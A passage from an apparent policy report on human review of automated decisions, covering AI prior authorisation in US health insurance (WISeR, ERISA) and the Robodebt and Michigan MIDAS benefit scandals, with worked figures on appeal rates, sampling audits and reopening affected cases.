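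The last column is based on the wording of each AI or review provision, and an insurer may have other duties under general state law. Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy with a nominal human reviewer, because an insurer could cite almost any second factor. Maryland requires the software to use individual information, which doesn't guarantee that a person reads it too. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) reports that four more states had recently passed laws or comprehensive restrictions by July 2026. Iowa's law, which has applied since July 2026, also permits AI in prior authorisation. Georgia's doesn't require insurers to tell patients or doctors that they use AI.

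The California and Medicare Advantage rules describe a real decision-maker, but they can't ensure that one exists. A patient receives much the same letter whether the clinician spent 20 minutes on the record or none. UnitedHealth's physicians comply with the Medicare rules if the company's account is correct, but if the plaintiffs are right, those rules failed for years to stop software from deciding, although the rule on medical history applied only from 2024. In either case, outsiders learned about the tool from journalists and then from a lawsuit, because a signed denial doesn't show how the insurer reached it.

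### WISeR and vendors with a stake in denials

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. WISeR, a federal pilot that began on 1 January 2026, changed that for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that private technology companies handle the reviews and that CMS invited them to use AI. Their pay depends on what the Government Accountability Office calls "requests that did not result in a paid claim".

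In Medicare's WISeR pilot, a human clinician must review every denial. The clinician works for the vendor, which earns money if Medicare doesn't pay. The vendor decides whether to approve each request. If the treating doctor goes ahead without approval, one of Medicare's existing claims contractors refuses the bill. CMS says that clinicians determine the recommendations not to pay and that the pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026).

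CMS added a financial safeguard, under which a vendor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But in 2022, patients and doctors appealed only 6.4% of prior authorisation denials in traditional Medicare. At that rate, a vendor would keep its payment for about 94 of every 100 denials even if patients won every appeal.

The appeal is also hard to reach. A doctor whose request the vendor refuses can resubmit it as often as necessary but can't appeal against the refusal. An appeal is possible only after someone has provided the treatment, billed Medicare and had the bill refused. If the patient gives up on the procedure, there is no refused bill to appeal, so the vendor's payment is never at risk.

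The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued in March 2026 for records on Medicare's AI prior authorization experiment. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for EFF that about 1,000 pages from the first months show widespread delays and denials, operational chaos and reports of harm to patients. Hanson describes a later batch, which shows that CMS confronted four of the six vendors between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) use that batch to argue for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government.

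These records don't establish that most denials were wrong, because EFF opposes the programme and launches often go badly. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), federal officials said that prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous". The letters do show that CMS was checking on its vendors, and this achieved more than a clinician's signature would have.

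Congress has not stopped Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot. A House committee took a step toward blocking it in June (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*), but the Senate defeated another attempt in July, voting along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

WISeR could have paid vendors a fixed fee per review, or a fee that depended on how often independent doctors agreed with them. Either would give the vendor, which employs the clinician, less reason to prefer a denial. A vendor on a fixed fee might still rush its reviews, but it would gain nothing by issuing denials.

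### Employer plans and Oliva's proposal

State laws like SB 1120 don't protect many people who get insurance through their jobs. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private employers' health plans and overrides state laws that relate to them. States can still regulate insurance that employers buy. But many employers pay claims from their own funds and hire an insurer only to administer the plan, and states generally can't regulate these "self-funded" plans as insurance. KFF notes that self-funded plans cover most workers with employer insurance and that no public data exist on these plans' prior authorisation decisions.

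Jennifer Oliva's article *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA*, which appeared online in May 2026, argues that ERISA leaves patients with few ways to challenge an algorithmic denial. The law blocks state rules and limits what patients can recover. A patient who wins in court can generally obtain the benefit the plan owed, but not compensation for harm suffered while going without treatment. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $20,000 operation may therefore risk little more than paying the $20,000 later.

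According to Monahan's review, Oliva proposes that states regulate the software as a product, much as the federal government regulates high-risk medical devices. New state offices staffed by data scientists, health researchers and civil rights lawyers would validate each algorithm before sale and monitor it afterwards. Vendors would have to disclose enough information to support patients' appeals, and patients could sue. Oliva argues that because these duties would fall on the vendor and not on the health plan, they would be general product rules, which ERISA doesn't override.

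Oliva accepts that courts might disagree, but says the law would still apply to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care, plans for public employees and churches, and insurance that employers buy. The Minnesota case casts some doubt on whether it would apply to Medicare Advantage, since the Medicare Act overrode several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. A rule aimed at software vendors might hold up better in court than a claim against an insurer, but nobody has tested this.

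Validation could catch an algorithm that systematically predicts too few days of care for stroke patients, a pattern no single appeal would reveal, but it wouldn't give those patients a human decision-maker. Federal rules partly address this in employer plans, but only for patients who appeal. The person who hears an appeal must not be the one who made the first decision or that person's subordinate, must not defer to that decision, and must consult a suitable health professional if the dispute involves medical judgement. Most of these plans must also offer a binding outside review.

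### The data a regulator would need

Insurers in the federal programmes must currently publish percentages but not the underlying counts. KFF points out that an insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals may have rejected them all or received none. Insurers also don't have to break the figures down by type of treatment or publish the reasons for denials.

CMS has proposed requiring insurers to report figures that include how many requests remain denied after appeal, and the administration says it intends to require more detailed reports from Medicare Advantage insurers starting with the 2027 plan year. A bill in Congress would also require reporting of the share of requests that insurers approve or deny using technology such as AI. This data would be useful, but a regulator still couldn't tell from it whether a reviewer had opened a patient's record.

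To check whether people are really reviewing denials, a regulator would need evidence such as access logs, reviewers' reasons and how often they disagreed with the software. It would also need to know each reviewer's specialty, and the targets and bonuses for everyone who handled the case, including staff who can't sign a denial. A regulator could request the documents on incentives every year, while the plaintiffs in Minnesota needed more than two years and a court order to get them.

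The number of cases per reviewer would alone help show whether reviewers have time to read the files. Suppose naviHealth's 122 medical directors each spend 1,500 hours a year on reviews, or 183,000 hours altogether. They would have half an hour per case if they reviewed 366,000 possible denials a year, but only three minutes if they reviewed ten times as many. At three minutes per case, a regulator could reasonably doubt that they read the clinical notes.

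For nH Predict, a regulator could also compare the day coverage ended with the day the tool projected. Good predictions would produce some matches. But if coverage ended on exactly the projected day far more often than patients in plans without the tool recovered on the day it would have projected for them, the projections would probably be driving the decisions. The regulator should then have independent physicians re-decide a random sample of denials, as the inspector general did, including denials that nobody appealed.

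Better data may also show that a review isn't worth having. In 2025 Massachusetts made insurers report the number of prior authorisation requests for each type of service. It then banned them from requiring prior authorisation for many services from in-network providers, including some for which insurers had approved most requests, such as physical therapy and scans for cancer patients.

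## Errors that repeat across many decisions

A successful appeal restores one person's money. If a faulty matching rule or a misreading of the law caused the error, the organisation has probably made the same mistake about other people. Most of them will never appeal, so the organisation has to find them itself, and its appeal figures are a poor guide to how many people are affected.

### What appeals leave uncorrected

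Suppose that in one year the benefits agency's officers override 100 of 10,000 recommendations to suspend payments, all correctly. The agency suspends the other 9,900 people's payments, 1,900 of them wrongly. Suppose also that a tenth of the wrongly suspended people appeal and 80% of them win, and that 2% of the 8,000 rightly suspended people appeal and a tenth of them win.

| | People suspended | Appeals | Successful appeals | Suspensions left in place |
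|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly suspended | 1,900 | 190 | 152 | 1,748 |
| Correctly suspended | 8,000 | 160 | 16 | 7,984 |
| Total | 9,900 | 350 | 168 | 9,732 |

The appeals correct 152 wrong suspensions and leave 1,748 in place. The 16 successful appeals in the second row are mistakes in the claimants' favour. Better reviewers wouldn't change much, since even perfect ones would leave 1,710 wrong suspensions. Correcting half of the 1,900 at the same success rate would require nearly 1,200 of the wrongly suspended people to appeal, more than six times as many as do now.

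People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical of those affected. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* argues that people with more money and know-how will appeal more often, so uncorrected errors will be concentrated among the disadvantaged. It therefore argues for audits or an ombudsman that tests the whole system over individual appeals.

### Why overturn rates mislead

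The agency's reviewers overturned 168 of 350 suspensions, or 48%, but only 19% of all suspensions were wrong. Applying the 48% to everyone suspended would give about 4,750 wrongly suspended people, two and a half times the real number. Readers could make the same mistake with the reversal rates in Medicare Advantage.

An overturn rate can also be too low. Suppose the reviewers only reread the file and overturn a tenth of the suspensions in each group. They would change 35 of 350 decisions, and the agency could announce that 90% of its disputed decisions were right.

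A falling overturn rate also does not show that decisions are improving. If a friendlier letter raised the share of correctly suspended people who appeal from 2% to 6%, the overturn rate would drop from 48% to 30% even if suspensions were no more accurate.

The ICO's draft guidance tells UK organisations to monitor and analyse the outcomes of human reviews, because a system may have a problem if reviewers regularly change its decisions. A high overturn rate is a good reason to investigate. Monitoring still matters when the rate is low, because the software may be lenient, reviewers may be timid or claimants may have given up.

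To measure the errors that appeals miss, the agency needs to review a random sample of the suspensions that nobody challenged, just as it samples cases to check its officers. In this example, 1,710 of the 9,550 unchallenged suspensions are wrong. A sample of 400 would turn up about 72 errors, from which the agency could estimate that between 1,400 and 2,100 people had wrongly lost money and not appealed. The review would take 400 hours, well under half the time the agency spends on appeals.

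A sample measures common errors well but can miss rare ones. If a fault affected only 30 of the 9,550 people, there would be more than a one in four chance that a sample of 400 included none of them. An appeal from one of the 30 might be the only sign of the fault.

### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against hundreds of thousands of people based on one bad assumption. The Department of Human Services had long checked benefit recipients' reported earnings against tax records. This produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Staff investigated the riskiest 20,000 or so and could require employers to supply figures. Robodebt started as a pilot in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. The department expected to pursue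 783,000 discrepancies in 2016–17, and saved effort partly by no longer asking employers for information.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. The system filled the gap by averaging:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Imagine a student who works for the first half of the tax year, earning A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then stops work, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the system assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400, the supposed overpayment is

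13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = A$3,900

With the scheme's 10% recovery fee, she would get a bill for A$4,290, although she owes nothing. This example simplifies the income test, but Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had also worked full-time for six months before studying.

Income averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and hardly any benefit recipients had steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes an analysis of recipients who had some income. The share with stable income over the year ranged from under 3% for youth payments to 5–10% for parenting payments.

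The department then left recipients to disprove the figure. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that if people didn't reply, or the department found their explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed it had overpaid them. It could take the money from their benefits or tax refunds, or send debt collectors. Some discrepancies dated from 2010–11, so people needed payslips from jobs they had left years before. In most cases, no official took part. The department's own lawyers had advised in December 2014 that it had to use the income people actually received in each fortnight.

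### Why tribunal losses didn't stop Robodebt

Many people who challenged their debts won. Between 2016 and 2022, according to Kyrou, the first tier of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Professor Carney, held that averaged tax data could not legally establish a debt.

The department complied in the individual case but kept using averaging for everybody else. First-tier hearings were private, and the tribunal didn't publish the decisions. An appeal to the second tier would usually have produced a published ruling, but the department never brought one. In May 2018 somebody advised against challenging a loss because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". In later cases, the department also didn't tell the tribunal about Carney's decision. It justified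 continuing by pointing out that not every tribunal member rejected averaging.

The department's managers may not have seen the pattern. In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the appeals branch says that its 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person, although they had other work. If the department had recorded the reason for each loss, averaging would have stood out in a simple count, without anyone having to read every decision.

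Amato's case was already before the Federal Court when the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke social security law. The government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone that November, 32 months after Carney's decision. By then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

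### What Michigan found when it reopened its fraud cases

MIDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, shows how much appeals can miss, because the state went back to the cases that nobody had appealed. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases. The agency reviewed 62,784 others:

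| Who made the finding | Unappealed cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). That is roughly nine times the number of cases that appeals had resolved. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

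Judges hearing appeals had changed 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. That figure covers every kind of dispute, so it isn't directly comparable with the 70%, but an official who relied on it would have badly underestimated the problem. Many people may not have known what to appeal. A state audit covered in FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them.

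In the reversed cases, the fraud accusation and the penalty were wrong, but the claimant hadn't always been entitled to the money. The agency says that in most of these cases it had overpaid people who hadn't intended to commit fraud.

An interim report from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals, all in cases where staff had been involved. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they said they hadn't. Australia made a similar mistake. In another 15%, staff reached the claimant and got new information.

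So most of the errors that remained despite human involvement came from one bad practice, which the staff had presumably applied as well. That is a problem for any safeguard that relies only on case-by-case checks. In *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, Sheehy and Ng propose letting software approve benefits but having a human review every refusal. They sensibly add a separate body that continually monitors the system, which could catch a faulty rule that each official applies in good faith.

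The 2017 review led to $20.8 million in refunds. Many people received nothing because the agency had never collected the penalty from them, and according to the interim report, it owed refunds in only 13% of reversed cases. A class action over the harm took much longer, and people waited nearly nine years for the settlement (University of Michigan, 2024).

### When to start an investigation

A reviewer who overturns a decision should record the cause of the error before closing the case. The benefits agency could use the stages on its process map as its list of causes, and Michigan's handful of categories shows that such a list can be short. Appeals that end without a ruling also need a recorded cause. Otherwise, the agency could keep a bad rule out of the figures by conceding every case that exposed it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) recommends that agencies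 send senior executives a quarterly report on themes in tribunal cases, including settlements, and on the rates of cases overturned, settled and withdrawn.

Somebody then has to decide how many similar errors justify an investigation. The benefits agency overturns about 14 suspensions a month. If these normally divide evenly between seven causes, each cause averages two a month, but chance alone will sometimes produce five or six. A lower threshold finds real faults sooner and gives more false alarms:

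| Investigate a cause after | False alarms a year | Average wait if a new fault raises the monthly number from two to four |
|---|---|---|
| 5 overturned decisions in a month | 4 or 5 | Just under 3 months |
| 6 overturned decisions in a month | 1 or 2 | Almost 5 months |

The lower threshold seems better here. Only 8% of wrongly suspended people appeal and win, so two extra overturned decisions a month suggest about 25 extra wrongful suspensions. Waiting two more months would harm about 50 more people. A false alarm might take 20 hours of work, if staff spend an hour on each of 20 similar cases.

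A single reasoned ruling that a practice is unlawful, like Carney's, should be enough to start an investigation. So should an unexplained jump in the number of adverse decisions or in the money they bring in. After Michigan introduced MIDAS, the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million, according to Psyche.

### Finding and reopening the other cases

If the investigation confirms a fault, the agency has to find everyone the fault could have affected. Suppose reviewers keep finding payslips that the software matched to claims by name alone. In the earlier example, 1,000 flagged claims had such matches, and 600 of the recommendations were wrong. If the officers' overrides and the appeals were spread evenly across all errors, officers would have caught 30 of the 600 and appeals another 46. That leaves 924 people suspended on name-only matches, 524 of them wrongly.

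Re-deciding all 924 cases at half an hour each would take 462 hours. If the reviewers found all 524 errors, each correction would take less than an hour. Even if they found only half, each would take less than two hours. By comparison, the 350 appeals took 1,050 hours and corrected 152 errors, at almost seven hours each.

This only works if the agency can tell which cases to open. *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), a later Ombudsman's report on the Robodebt refunds, criticises the agency for not recording how it had calculated each debt, which meant it had to work out afterwards which debts relied on averaging. Manthorpe also thought the agency should have paused recovery of every debt under the programme at once and restarted only after ruling out averaging. Instead, some people kept repaying while the agency looked for their files.

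The benefits agency should likewise stop suspending payments on name-only matches while it searches. At last year's rate, a month's pause would prevent about 50 wrongful suspensions and delay about 33 correct ones. The delay would cost some money, but the agency could shorten it by having officers compare tax numbers before confirming a match.

The agency should pause the harmful action and let claimants keep their money. Michigan ended automatic fraud findings in 2015, but Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that in December 2022 the state's agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and hadn't paid the claims in nearly 80% of them. Some of those claims were no doubt fraudulent, but for an honest claimant, waiting months for a human to review a flag has much the same effect as a refusal.

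Nobody should have to apply to have their case reopened. The agency should write to everyone affected, say what went wrong and tell them they needn't do anything. Manthorpe's report identifies two groups that are easy to leave out. Some people had "agreed" to an averaged income, perhaps because they had no payslips to contradict it. Others had appealed and lost, and they were worse off than people who had never appealed, because in April 2021 the agency still hadn't found a way to refund debts that the tribunal had upheld.

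Reopening a case also means deciding who has to prove what. Michigan reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers were reluctant to supply one. Some people who had committed fraud will have benefited from that rule. But the agency had made the accusation, and it had little evidence for it without weekly figures.

Finally, the agency should publish the cause of the error, how many people it affected, how many cases the agency has corrected and how much it has repaid. It should also publish the results of the random sample, which show whether the problem has gone away.

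Australia has made some of this compulsory for its new tribunal, which replaced the old one in October 2024. The tribunal must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law, its president must report systemic problems to ministers, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou is confident that these powers together would have exposed Robodebt, but they may not always change what an agency does. That same October, the social services department announced that it would recalculate another group of debts using its own reading of the law, despite a tribunal decision in August that cast doubt on its method. But because the department announced this publicly, somebody could challenge it.

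### Regulators, ombudsmen and courts

When an agency doesn't want to find its own mistakes, someone outside the agency has to find them. An ombudsman can often investigate a whole system without waiting for a complaint, but the investigation depends on what officials disclose. In 2017 Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, accepted that Robodebt's debts were accurate given the information the department had, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation.

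Glenn also rejected press reports of a 20% "error rate". The figure was the share of cases in which the department contacted somebody and then raised no debt, and it had been similar under the old manual process. Glenn was right that it didn't measure errors. But it also didn't show that the debts were correct, because people who never replied received a debt whether or not they owed anything. Checking a random sample of those debts against employers' records would have been much more informative.

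The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit the technical side and fairness of automated decisions. Such a body could draw its own sample of decisions, so it would depend less on what the agency chose to tell it. Data protection regulators can also act against a practice that affects thousands of people, as the Dutch fine against Uber shows, but a fine doesn't by itself compensate anyone.

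Courts can order compensation and declare a practice unlawful. An agency can avoid a ruling in a test case by settling with the person who brought it, and Kyrou concedes this could still happen under the new Australian system. This is harder in a class action, where the settlement has to cover the whole group. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million for about 125,000 Robodebt claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, on top of an earlier settlement of A$112 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the new payments are due before the end of 2026, more than nine years after Carney's decision.
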